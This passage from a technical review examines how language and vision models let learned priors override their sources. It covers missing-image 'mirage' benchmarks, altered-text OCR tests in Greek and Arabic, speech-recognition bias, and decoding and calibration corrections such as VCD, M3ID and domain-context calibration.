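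GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly without images and 65.5% with them, which gives a mirage-score of 67%. Each question has five options, so chance accuracy (c) is 20% and the corrected score is 52%.

Luck matters even more when several models take the test and one correct answer is enough to count. In the five-model experiment above, for 61% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Ahmed and colleagues calculated that five models choosing at random would have reached 70%. Luck contributes much less on open-ended questions, excluding yes/no ones, and the five models reached 17.5% on those.

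This complicates B-Clean, a filter that Asadi and colleagues propose for existing benchmarks. It removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 77% of MicroVQA. If each question had five options, the filter would have removed about 49% (1 − 0.8³) even if all three models had guessed at random, so it discards many questions that do require the image.

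The filter also changes what the remaining questions measure, because it keeps only those the models answered incorrectly without images. A model that gave the same answers with images would score zero. After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images dropped from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random choice. We would expect a score below chance if GPT-5.1 often repeated its earlier answer after seeing the image, although unusually tempting wrong options could also produce one.

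### How the prompt presents the missing source

Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with removing the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when an added instruction said the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and a reason. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher without the instruction in 23 subjects, higher with it in five, and tied in two.

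Their explanation is that the two prompts put the model in different modes. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from the wording of the question. When the prompt implies that there is an image, it answers as it would in an ordinary test, using patterns it has learned from similar questions and their answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which fits this account. But the comparison used one model and one wording, and the researchers did not examine how the model works internally. The instruction to write a reason might also have affected accuracy by itself.

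A model's prior depends on the prompt, so two ways of removing the source can give different PMI values for the same word. For a system that normally receives a source, it is better to remove the source without telling the model, because the rest of the prompt stays as it is in ordinary use. Asking the model to guess is likely to underestimate the prior.

Wording has large effects on mirage rates too. An instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations, raised the rate to 90–100% for most models on Phantom-0. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that wording can also have the opposite effect. They gave models a mixture of correct, unrelated and black images. When the image was unrelated or black, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing uncertainty 76% of the time and GPT-5.4 97% of the time. When the prompt also asked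 the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, they accepted only 15% and 24% of these images as related, respectively. The 76% and 97% figures are probably inflated, because an honest description of an unrelated image would also count as a confident answer.

The result may also depend on what replaces the source. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) omits the recording instead of substituting silence, because silence is itself an input that could affect the answer. Other stand-ins, such as black images or random words from the domain, could affect it too. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models were consistently better at noticing that part of a document was missing when a placeholder marked the gap. A marker like "[article missing]" is therefore likely to produce more refusals than an empty space.

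### Topics that a text does not discuss

To test summaries, researchers have usually left the documents in place and asked about a topic the documents don't cover. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, paired 250 sets of news articles or conversations with a subtopic that fit the general theme but was absent from the documents. They instructed the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1, the best of the five models, correctly declined about 71% of the time. Models generally declined less often as the number of documents grew from two to ten.

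*TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) studied how models summarise topics that a text barely mentions. Five models summarised 100 transcripts of interviews and council meetings, with three topics for each transcript, and professional linguists checked every sentence. In the interviews, 17.5% of sentences about main topics were unsupported or wrong, compared with 27.8% of sentences about marginal topics. In the council meetings, the figures were 14.4% and 27.8%. Much of the increase came from information that wasn't in the transcript. Tang and colleagues attribute this to models using their own knowledge when the text contains little about the topic.

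GPT-3.5 Turbo added far less outside information on marginal topics than the other models did, and often wrote about something else in the transcript instead. Belem and colleagues counted any summary as a failure, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's 79% in the other study may include accurate summaries of the wrong subtopic. Those would be failures to follow instructions, and would not be evidence about the model's prior.

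These models are now old, and tests of newer ones mostly use questions instead of summaries. In *MGAL* (2026), average accuracy on questions about long documents fell from 73% to 31% without the document. A model could still give "2030" as the target year for a malaria goal, which is well known. But when asked about obstacles, it answered "many" where the document named two, the kind of generic answer a domain prior would produce. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash language puzzles with one essential example removed. The models almost never declined to answer, although they were instructed to when the information was insufficient. Newer models therefore still answer without adequate evidence in some settings, but these results are not comparable with the 44% and 79%.

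### How to run the test

A practical version of the test uses four prompts, shown here for the summariser. The prompt without a topic is the control, because its outputs show how often the model produces a word from its general priors about articles alone.

| Prompt | Article | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this article about the economy" | Included | Ordinary behaviour |
| "Summarise this article about the economy" | Left out | The domain prior |
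| "Summarise this article" | Left out | General expectations, without the topic |
| "The article is missing. Guess its summary" | Left out, with the topic stated | The effect of announcing the absence |

The sources should be typical of the system's real work. About 100 sources, with five answers to each at the system's normal settings, is reasonable. Answers to the same article tend to be similar, so extra articles provide more evidence than extra answers. Each prompt without an article is the same every time, so it needs repeated sampling. The 200 repetitions used for the medical diagnoses are a sensible target. With 200 answers, a word that appears in half of them has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and a word that never appears probably has a true rate below 1.5%. For question answering, where each question makes a different prompt, 100 to 200 questions serve the same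 purpose as repeated sampling.

Before the run, someone must check that the source is gone. File names, captions and stored search results can all reveal it. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a procedure for a system that retrieves scientific papers. The developers ask the system 50 questions, both with the full library and with a copy that lacks the 49 papers containing the answers. A check before every run confirms that these papers are in the library and absent from the copy. A search index added later still contained the papers, which invalidated the procedure until the developers noticed and removed them. They also switched off internet access because the papers were available online.

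Testers should offer the option to abstain only in a separate run. Adding "If there is no article, write NO SOURCE" to each prompt measures whether the model detects that the article is missing, but each refusal hides what it would otherwise have written, so the prior has to be measured without this line. A model that passes the abstention test can still have the original fault and add a "warning" when it summarises a real article.

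The prompt that includes the article also needs the abstention line, because some models decline to answer whatever they are given. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models abstained on 0% to 63% of multiple-choice questions that included the correct option. Replacing that option with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

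The last step is to compare the answers. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) give a working rule for questions about images. They label an answer mirage-like if the model gives the same answer with and without the image and the word overlap between the two texts (cosine similarity) is above 0.7. If the model declines to answer without the image, they count its answer with the image as based on the image. If it answers confidently both times but differently, they label the case ambiguous, because the image may have informed the second answer or only triggered a different guess. The 0.7 threshold won't suit every task. Comparing two answers that were both given with the source shows how much answers vary by chance, and a person should check a sample of any automatic judge's decisions.

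For summaries, counting particular words or claims is more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "warning" appears in 5% of summaries when the model is given neither topic nor article and in 30% when it is given only the topic, so the topic raises the rate by 25 percentage points. Suppose the word also appears in 24% of summaries of articles that, on a careful reading, contain no warning. Those articles should have brought the rate close to zero but lowered it by only 6 points, so the model is giving them too little weight.

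That comparison works only if some of the articles lack what the prior predicts. If nearly every article contains a warning, a model that reads the articles will write the same summaries as one that doesn't, and the only way to tell the two models apart is to alter the articles.

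## Testing a model on sources that say something unusual

A tester can check whether a model will abandon an expectation by showing it a source that clearly contradicts that expectation. For example, the tester could change "Speaker" to "Squeaker" on a page, print the page cleanly and ask the model for a transcript. A correct transcript would contain "Squeaker", but a model that follows its prior would write something more ordinary, such as "Speaker".

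The altered word must be easy to read. If it were smudged, "Speaker" could be the best guess from the evidence, just as "loss" was for the badly smudged word in a company's accounts. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) therefore changes characters instead of hiding them and keeps the text fully legible, so every page contains enough evidence for the right answer.

The type of mistake also matters. Writing "Speaker" for "Squeaker" is a repair, because it moves the text towards what the model would predict. Writing "Squeakcr" is an ordinary misreading. An error rate counts both, so a rise in errors on altered pages doesn't by itself show that a prior caused it.

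### Absurd words and random letters

Liang and colleagues printed the text of 112 English pages as clean images. In a second version, they replaced important nouns, verbs and phrases with absurd but similar-looking alternatives, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In a third, every word was a string of 2 to 10 random upper- and lowercase letters. The table gives DeepSeek-OCR's precision, a measure of how much of its output matches the page, at three levels of compression.

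| Compression | Original text | Absurd words | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 88.0% | 76.8% | 19.8% |
| Medium | 95.2% | 91.6% | 42.1% |
| Weakest | 97.9% | 97.3% | 61.7% |

At the weakest compression, absurd words lowered the score by only 0.6 points, so DeepSeek-OCR does not routinely replace them. Page length also mattered. At the strongest compression, absurd words lowered the score by 2.4 points on pages of 600–700 tokens and by 23 points on pages of 1,100–1,200 tokens, where the same compressed image has to hold more text.

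One altered sentence contains the phrase "has already been breadboxed in other whispers of the Squeaker". DeepSeek-OCR wrote "Square" for "Squeaker" and, later in the sentence, "rebroadcast" for "rebound". Liang and colleagues take both errors as signs that the model substituted probable language for the visible words. "Square" is more common than "Squeaker", though the model didn't restore the original word, "Speaker". "Rebroadcast" is rarer than "rebound", but it suits a sentence about not repeating earlier material, so context may have mattered more than word frequency.

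Random letters lowered scores far more, even at the weakest compression. But the score of PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that keeps visual recognition separate from language modelling, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%, so the strings were legible to at least one system.

Liang and colleagues conclude that end-to-end models, which predict text directly from the image, depend heavily on priors and that traditional pipelines are much more robust, but their results vary within both groups. Among the end-to-end models, the loss on random letters ranged from 17 points for the larger version of MonkeyOCR to 68 points for DeepSeek-OCR at its strongest compression. Of the two pipelines, only PaddleOCR-v5 worked. MinerU scored below 10% even on ordinary text because it treated the whole page as a single box.

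### Ancient Greek and Arabic

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in two scripts that are harder for text recognition. It tests five vision-language models and two traditional recognisers, Tesseract and Kraken, which don't choose each token based on the text they have already written.

On ordinary scans, neither type of system was clearly more accurate. In Greek, Kraken and a vision-language model called LightOnOCR both had a median character error rate of 4.1%. The researchers then printed clean pages with altered text. In one version they shuffled the words in each sentence, and in another they rearranged all the letters in each sentence but kept the word lengths. They scored every transcript against the altered text. The table shows the median rise in the character error rate, in percentage points.

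| System | Shuffled words, Greek | Shuffled words, Arabic | Rearranged letters, Greek | Rearranged letters, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.0 | −0.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Kraken | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 0.2 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 42.5 | 26.2 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 17.1 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.4 | 1.2 | 16.9 | 10.6 |

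When the letters changed, every vision-language model lost more accuracy than either traditional recogniser, in both scripts. On the Greek scans, LightOnOCR's error rate rose by 12.6 points and Kraken's by 2.8. A test on ordinary pages would not have shown this difference, because the two had matched before the change.

Shuffling words had little effect, presumably because each word was still familiar. The relevant priors seem to concern spelling and vocabulary more than sentence structure.

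### Are strange strings simply harder to read?

The main objection to these experiments is that strange strings may be harder to read for reasons other than a prior. Letters like "o", "s" and "v" differ from their capitals mainly in size, and "l" and "I" are nearly identical in many fonts. Ordinary spelling usually shows which letter is meant, but random mixed-case text doesn't. The part of a model that processes the image may also handle unfamiliar letter combinations badly before any language modelling begins. Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect such difficulties.

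A model can also lose accuracy on random text even if its prior never overrides a clear letter. The prior normally helps the model read letters it sees poorly, but it can't help when the text is random. Precision on random text therefore mostly measures how much the model normally benefits from its prior. To learn how often the prior overrides clear evidence, a tester has to count repairs.

Running a second recogniser on the same images, as both studies did, rules out bad printing as the explanation, but it remains possible that one model's image processing is worse at handling unfamiliar strings.

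Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, so rearranging them changes their shapes too. As a further control, Karamolegkou and colleagues kept vowel marks attached to their letters and recorded how many letter shapes and joined letters had changed, and how much the printed text had grown or shrunk. None of these changes consistently predicted the loss of accuracy.

Testers also need to check how much text is on a page. At the weakest compression in the table above, DeepSeek-OCR copied the opening of a 2,500-token story almost perfectly, but at 3,000 tokens it began with an invented statement about the growth of the Internet. A test page must stay well below such a limit to be a clear source for that model.

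The type of error is more direct evidence of a prior. On the ordinary Arabic scans, 44.5% of the vision-language models' wrong words were real words, compared with 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken. In Greek, the figures were 27.2%, 21.2% and 17.1%. A prior for real words would produce this pattern, but most of the wrong words were not real words, so replacing unclear words with real ones explains only a minority of the errors.

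Repairs are also inconsistent. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compared a Qwen vision-language model with TrOCR, a model built for text recognition. In many cases where the image was unclear, Qwen chose a plausible word, but this affected particular words and didn't shift all its errors in one direction. On the Uruguayan documents, Gardella and colleagues found that the same model could correct one misspelling and leave another. Surya made fewer corrections than the other vision-language models, but often read unclear words in these Spanish documents as English ones. DocTR, a traditional system, didn't seem to correct spelling at all, though its misreadings still changed the text. A test therefore needs many altered words, and a model that makes few repairs may still produce an inaccurate transcript.

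A useful extra control is to print the altered word among unrelated words, in the same font and with as much text on the page. If a model reads "Squeaker" correctly there but as "Square" in the original sentence, it can read the word, and the sentence caused the error.

### How much each word depended on the image

Image gain measures how much the image contributed to each token that a model wrote:

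image gain = log p(token | image, text so far) − log p(token | text so far)

This is the PMI between the token and the image, with the earlier text held fixed. Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated it for three models' transcripts of ordinary scans. They compared errors in accents and similar details, where the letter itself was right, with errors that substituted a different word.

Similar errors depended on the image to different degrees. In Greek, the median image gain for substituted words was 0.17 in olmOCR, so the image typically made the wrong word only 1.2 times as probable. In Qwen3-VL-8B it was 1.97, or about seven times as probable, so something on the page led the model to its wrong words. The contrast also held within pages, where olmOCR's substitutions had lower image gain than its accent slips and Qwen3-VL-8B's had higher. In Arabic, substitutions had the lower median in all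 three models.

Image gain is more useful for explaining an error that someone has already found than for finding errors. Correct tokens can have low image gain when the preceding text makes them predictable. This was true of many correct Greek tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose median was only 0.45. Errors can also have high image gain. The Greek errors with the highest medians, between 4.1 and 5.7, were those in which models replaced Greek letters with similar-looking Latin ones.

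### Two attempts to strengthen the image

If some errors come from neglecting the image, a decoder could favour words that the image makes more probable. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a method from Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, estimates the prior by running the model a second time on an image covered in random noise. The researchers illustrate this with a black banana. As they add noise, the probability of "black" falls, and the model favours "yellow" and "green". VCD then combines the two runs:

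score = (1 + α) × score with clear image − α × score with noisy image

At the usual setting, α = 1, each token's probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the clear image, divided by its probability with the noisy one. Suppose the clear image gives "yellow" 0.5 and "black" 0.4, and the noisy image gives them 0.8 and 0.05. The results are 0.31 for "yellow" and 3.2 for "black", so "black" is about 10 times as likely. Because dividing by a tiny probability could also promote nonsense, VCD excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability given the clear image.

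M3ID, which Favero, Zancato and colleagues describe in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, removes the image entirely for the second run. Its correction is therefore a multiple of image gain:

score = log p(token | image, text so far) + w × image gain

The weight w is e^(λt) − 1, where t is the number of tokens so far. With λ = 0.02, it is 0.02 for the first token and about 0.5 after 20. Favero and colleagues made the weight grow because they found that the image had less influence as a caption got longer. They apply no correction when the model is already confident about the next token.

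In a 7-billion-parameter model's captions, M3ID reduced the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture from 8.1% to 5.9%. But if the correction is too strong, the model can omit things that are both predictable and present. For example, Favero and colleagues note that a caption for a picture of a dog on a leash beside a man might leave out the man.

Karamolegkou and colleagues tried both methods on their ordinary scans. The table shows the change in median character error rate, in percentage points. Negative numbers are improvements, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

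| Model | VCD, Greek | VCD, Arabic | M3ID, Greek | M3ID, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −2.95* | −1.06* | +7.76* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −0.50* | −1.73* | +2.91* |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +1.31* | +0.55 | +2.30 | Incomplete |

For the two Qwen models, M3ID helped in Greek and hurt in Arabic, while VCD helped in Arabic and had no detectable effect in Greek. The researchers gave the models whole pages in Greek but single lines in Arabic, so the script may not be the reason for the difference. They also replaced M3ID's original rule about confident predictions with a cap of 0.5 on the weight.

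Image gain didn't predict which model would benefit from M3ID. In Greek, M3ID helped Qwen3-VL-8B most, although that model's wrong words already depended on the image more than olmOCR's did. M3ID can correct an error only if the right word has higher image gain than the wrong one, which can't be determined from the wrong word's gain alone.

A lower error rate on ordinary scans also doesn't show that a model relies more on the page. In the same study, Qwen3-VL-8B rewrote each system's transcript without seeing the image, so it could add only prior knowledge. The rewriting still significantly improved the transcripts of four of the seven systems in Greek. In Arabic it made six of the seven worse, and it did the most harm to Kraken, the most accurate system. Running VCD and M3ID on altered pages and counting how often the alterations are repaired would better test whether these methods reduce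 reliance on the prior.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, raise a similar doubt about VCD's results on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are in a picture. On one part, the model they tested answered "yes" too rarely. VCD raised its share of "yes" answers from 39% to 46% and its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" too often, VCD made it do so more often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Telling the model to answer "yes" where possible produced gains comparable to VCD's.

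### Missing words and unfamiliar voices

The speech equivalent of an altered page would be a recording in which one clearly spoken word replaces another, such as "held" in place of "fell". In a similar experiment, Sailor and colleagues silenced words instead of replacing them. But silence doesn't contradict the expected word, so a model that restores a silenced word might still transcribe a different word correctly if it were clearly spoken.

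The objection about strange strings could apply to audio too, because an edit might disturb the whole recording. As a control, Sailor and colleagues looked at words they had left intact. About 70% of the silenced words and phrases lost more than half their probability, compared with 1.3% of intact words at least two positions away. Noise and music worked about as well as silence, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of edit.

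*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tests nine speech recognisers on different speakers saying the same words. Wav2Vec2 has no language model, three versions of Whisper learned one implicitly from transcripts, and five systems pass the audio to a pretrained language model. If a strong language prior overrides unfamiliar speech, we might expect those five to be less accurate for some groups of speakers. One dataset, Fair-Speech, has about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results. The table gives word error rates for four of the systems.

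| System | Language model | White speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | None | 26.3% | 41.6% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | Pretrained | 7.6% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Pretrained | 2.8% | 8.5% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine systems. A language prior can't be the only cause, because the gap also appears in Wav2Vec2. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models don't amplify racial bias. They divided the highest error rate for any ethnic group by the lowest, and got 2.3 for Granite-Speech-8B and 3.1 to 4.0 for the Whisper models.

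That conclusion depends on the groups compared. The ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates ranged from 1.1 to 1.8 in the Whisper models and from 1.3 to 3.7 in the systems with pretrained language models. But Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors for both groups. The systems also differ in their training data and in how they process audio, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

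Whisper-large-v3 showed the clearest signs of a prior when it transcribed Indian-accented English from another dataset. For every 100 spoken words, it added 9.6 that nobody had said, compared with about 1 for American accents. All five systems with pretrained language models stayed below 3.1 on the same recordings. Most of Whisper's additions were repeated phrases or minor completions, but about 9% were invented content. When a speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", Whisper ended the sentence with "go and see what happens", replacing an unusual phrase with a common one.

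When sound was missing, speech recognition systems with pretrained language models sometimes invented fewer words than systems without them. After Ginjala and colleagues removed 30% of the audio from Fair-Speech, the smallest Whisper model added 51,797 words, mostly in repetitive loops, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B added 1,353. A prior can also enter through the part of a system that processes sound. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* that training this part jointly with a language model can teach it linguistic shortcuts.

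### Changing the topic instead of the language

A test of a domain prior needs altered text that is ordinary language and unusual only for its topic. Random letters, misspellings and absurd words are unusual in any text, so they test the language prior instead. Counterfactual passages in question answering contradict a memorised fact, so they don't meet the condition either.

In a matched swap, the tester replaces a word that is typical of the topic with one that is equally common in general text but unusual for that topic. The two words should also look or sound alike and fit the same sentence. Suppose that "bonds" and "ponds" pass these checks. The tester can put the line "The council sold two of its ponds last year" in an article about the economy and in one about wildlife, then do the same with "bonds", which makes four pages. The table shows invented results, as the percentage of pages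 on which a model writes the other word instead of the one on the page.

| The line says | Economics article | Wildlife article |
|---|---|---|
| "bonds" | 1% write "ponds" | 4% write "ponds" |
| "ponds" | 9% write "bonds" | 2% write "bonds" |

Errors towards the topic's typical word average 6.5% (9% and 4%), and errors away from it average 1.5% (1% and 2%). The 5-point difference is the effect of the topic. If "ponds" were harder to read than "bonds", it would be harder in both articles, so that effect would cancel out in the difference. Chance is unlikely to produce a difference this large across about 400 pages of each type with many different word pairs.

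If the model's probabilities are available, the same four pages can also reveal whether it overrates the prior or underrates the source, which an error alone can't. Let q be the log-odds of "bonds" against "ponds" when the tester blanks out the word, and d the log-odds when the word is visible. If d = a × q + e, where a is the weight on the prior and e is the contribution of the visible word, then

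a = (d in economics − d in wildlife) / (q in economics − q in wildlife)

Suppose q is +3 in the economics article, which is 20 to 1 in favour of "bonds", and −3 in the wildlife article. The printed word is "ponds", and d in the economics article is −1, so the model only narrowly prefers "ponds". If d in the wildlife article is −7, then a is 1 and e is −4. The prior has the correct weight, but the model treats a clearly printed word as evidence of only 55 to 1. If d in the wildlife article is −13 instead, then a is 2 and e is −7. The model treats the word as evidence of about 1,100 to 1 but counts the prior twice. The calculation assumes the printed word contributes equally in both articles, so it needs checking with several word pairs.

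A word can be related to a topic without being typical of it, and word swaps should test the two separately. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether language models assign higher probability to possible events than to impossible ones. They did much worse when the word that made an event impossible was related to the context, so a model can give a related word a high probability even when it makes no sense. In "The company reported a record profit", a tester could replace "profit" with "invoice", which is related to business but unusual in that phrase, or with "parrot", which is unrelated. A model that changes only "parrot" back to "profit" is probably responding to the general topic, while one that also changes "invoice" is responding to the specific phrase.

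To test a summariser, the tester writes two versions of an article that differ in a statement that belongs in the summary. One version of an economic article might open with a business group's "warning" to small firms and the other with its "tribute" to them. The rest of the article must fit both versions, or the model could reasonably infer a warning from the other paragraphs. Obituaries can provide the opposite case, because "tribute" is the typical word there. The tester then counts how often the summaries keep the statement, replace it with the typical one or leave it out. Omissions need a separate count because dropping an unusual statement is a different fault from inventing a warning.

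## Estimating the prior and correcting choices among fixed answers

Once tests suggest that a prior is affecting the output, the tester can estimate its strength. This is easiest when the model must choose from a fixed list of answers, such as the labels "hate" and "neutral", because the tester only has to read a few probabilities. The tester runs the model on the real text, runs it again on a reference prompt without the text, and divides each answer's first probability by its second. The logarithm of that ratio is the answer's PMI. The corrected choice is the answer with the highest ratio, because the text raised its probability the most proportionally.

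### What each reference prompt removes

A model can favor an answer for several reasons other than what the text says. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the model's general preference for a label word, the effect of the examples and wording in the prompt, and the effect of the texts' topic. Dividing by the answer's probability under a reference prompt removes only the effects that are also present in that prompt. The table shows this for a classifier of social media posts.

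| Reference prompt | What the model receives | What division removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Only the marker that opens a text | General preference for a label word | Effects of the instructions, the examples and the topic |
| Neutral filler | The usual prompt, with "N/A" as the post | Preference for the word, effects of the instructions and examples | The effect of the topic |
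| Short domain phrase | Only the words just before the answer, such as "The label is" | Preference for the word as an answer of this kind | Effects of the examples and the topic |
| Random words from the collection | The usual prompt, with words from many posts in place of the post | All of the above, and the effect of the topic's vocabulary | Anything that depends on how words combine |

Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023), in *GEN-Z*, use the empty prompt as one of their baselines. The neutral filler comes from contextual calibration, which Tony Zhao and colleagues published in 2021. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies it by replacing only the test sentence with "N/A" and keeping the heading, the list of labels and the examples unchanged. This takes one extra call for each order of the labels. A system that chooses new examples for every text needs more calls,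 because the prior changes every time. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) considers a separate estimate for each text impractical in real-time systems.

"N/A" is not always neutral. Fei and colleagues found that dividing by the answer probabilities for "N/A" made GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lean towards "positive" on reviews. A single random English word worked better on average, and random text about as long as the real texts worked even better.

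Kumar and colleagues avoid a reference prompt by giving the model a description of each label, such as "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race", and measuring how probable the post is after it. By Bayes' theorem, p(post | label) is proportional to p(label | post) / p(label) for a given post, so this measure already accounts for the label's prior probability. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J had a macro-F1 score of 14.7 when it predicted the label directly, 38.7 after division by the empty-prompt probability, and 55.8 with the reversed method. Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The reversed method requires the probability of the input text, which many commercial services don't provide.

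### Answers that compete with other wordings

Holtzman and colleagues introduced the short domain phrase for multiple-choice questions. Their score, domain-conditional PMI, ranks the answers by

p(answer | question) / p(answer | domain phrase)

In the earlier example, "The bar closed because", the domain phrase is "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than "it was 3 AM", although bars usually close at a fixed hour. Dividing each ending's probability by its probability after "because" alone reversed the order. Another reason estimates without any text were unstable is that many answers are rare on web pages.

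The correction was meant to address competition between different wordings of an answer. One question asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible answer, so much of it goes to "Bathtub", which isn't one of the options. The effect can be large even between answers that mean almost the same thing. The log-probability of "it was 3 AM" was about −16 and that of a version with 3:30 was about −20, so the second was about 55 times less probable. Dividing by the answer's probability without the question helps because an unusual wording is improbable with or without the question.

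Domain bias is a different problem. "Hate" can be too probable because a post is about immigration, even if no other wording competes with "neutral". The word "because" makes a cause likely to come next but has nothing to do with bars, so dividing by an answer's probability after "because" removes little of the subject's effect. In their method, "domain" mostly means the kind of answer expected.

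The table shows some of their results for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. "Prior alone" is the accuracy from choosing the answer that is most probable after the domain phrase, without using the question.

| Task | Prior alone | Highest probability | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 10.6% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| TREC (type of question) | 22.6% | 47.2% | 58.4% |
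| COPA (causes and effects) | 56.0% | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| AG News (topic of an article) | 25.0% | 75.4% | 74.7% |
| HellaSwag (ending of a passage) | 43.5% | 57.6% | 53.5% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 36.2% | 73.5% | 63.3% |

Across the 16 test sets, division raised accuracy on 12, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on three. The first column helps to explain the pattern. On OpenBookQA, the prior scores well below the 25% expected from random choice among four options, so removing it helps. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag it scores above 25%, so division discards useful information. Holtzman and colleagues found that many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, such as a textbook sentence about evaporation. In HellaSwag, the wrong endings are often strange in themselves, which the model can detect without the passage. COPA is a partial exception because its prior was slightly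 better than chance, yet division helped. Anyone with a labelled sample should still check the accuracy of the prior alone before dividing by it.

The evidence that competition between wordings caused the errors is mixed. Holtzman and colleagues removed this competition by rewriting the COPA questions so that the options came first and the model scored the same text each time ("It was 3 AM so the bar closed"). In the four GPT-3 models, this changed the accuracy of the plain method by only −1.6 to +1.0 points, whereas division on the original questions added 1.2 to 6.0 points. The rewritten questions may have been less natural, which could have hidden a benefit, but part of the gain from division may also come from something other than removing the competition.

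### Labels that suit the topic

Fei and colleagues studied domain bias directly. They give the example of a model that decides from medical notes whether a patient is "sick" or "healthy". Medical notes are mostly about illness, so their ordinary vocabulary may bias the model towards "sick", whatever a particular note says.

They tested this idea on a collection of tweets with two nearly balanced classes, "hate" and "neutral". When GPT-J received random English words in place of a tweet, it gave the two labels roughly equal probability. When it received random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. Random words from a nearly balanced collection don't justify odds of 19 to 1, though a slight lean towards "hate" might be reasonable because some of the words came from hateful tweets. The same test on film reviews produced no such shift.

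Their measure of domain-label bias is half the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

bias = ½ Σ |p(label | random English words) − p(label | random words from the collection)|

If the random English words give exactly 0.50 for each label, the bias for the tweets is ½ (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. A bias of zero would mean that the collection's vocabulary made no difference. Across 24 datasets, the bias was generally largest for tasks such as detecting hate, irony and offensive language, and smallest for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Mostly the same datasets had the most bias in all five GPT models tested, so the bias depends heavily on the texts and labels and is not specific to one model.

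The correction, domain-context calibration, needs no labelled texts:

1. Pool the words of a set of texts from the collection. In their tests, 50 texts were enough.
2. Draw as many words at random as an average text contains.
3. Put these words into the usual prompt in place of a text, and record the probability of each label.
4. Repeat the last two steps until there are 20 random texts, and average the probabilities. The average is the estimated prior, q(label).
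5. For each real text, divide the probability of each label by q(label) and choose the label with the highest result.

The table gives GPT-J's macro-F1 scores with eight labelled examples in the prompt. A model that always gives the same label scores about 33 when two classes are equally common, so GPT-J's uncorrected result on the hateful tweets was no better than that.

| Texts | Uncorrected | Divided by "N/A" prior | Divided by random-word prior |
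|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 32.8 | 36.4 | 61.2 |
| Offensive tweets | 59.4 | 51.0 | 68.3 |
| Financial statements | 46.4 | 46.7 | 61.6 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 93.1 | 91.3 | 93.1 |
| Average of 24 datasets | 48.9 | 50.1 | 59.1 |

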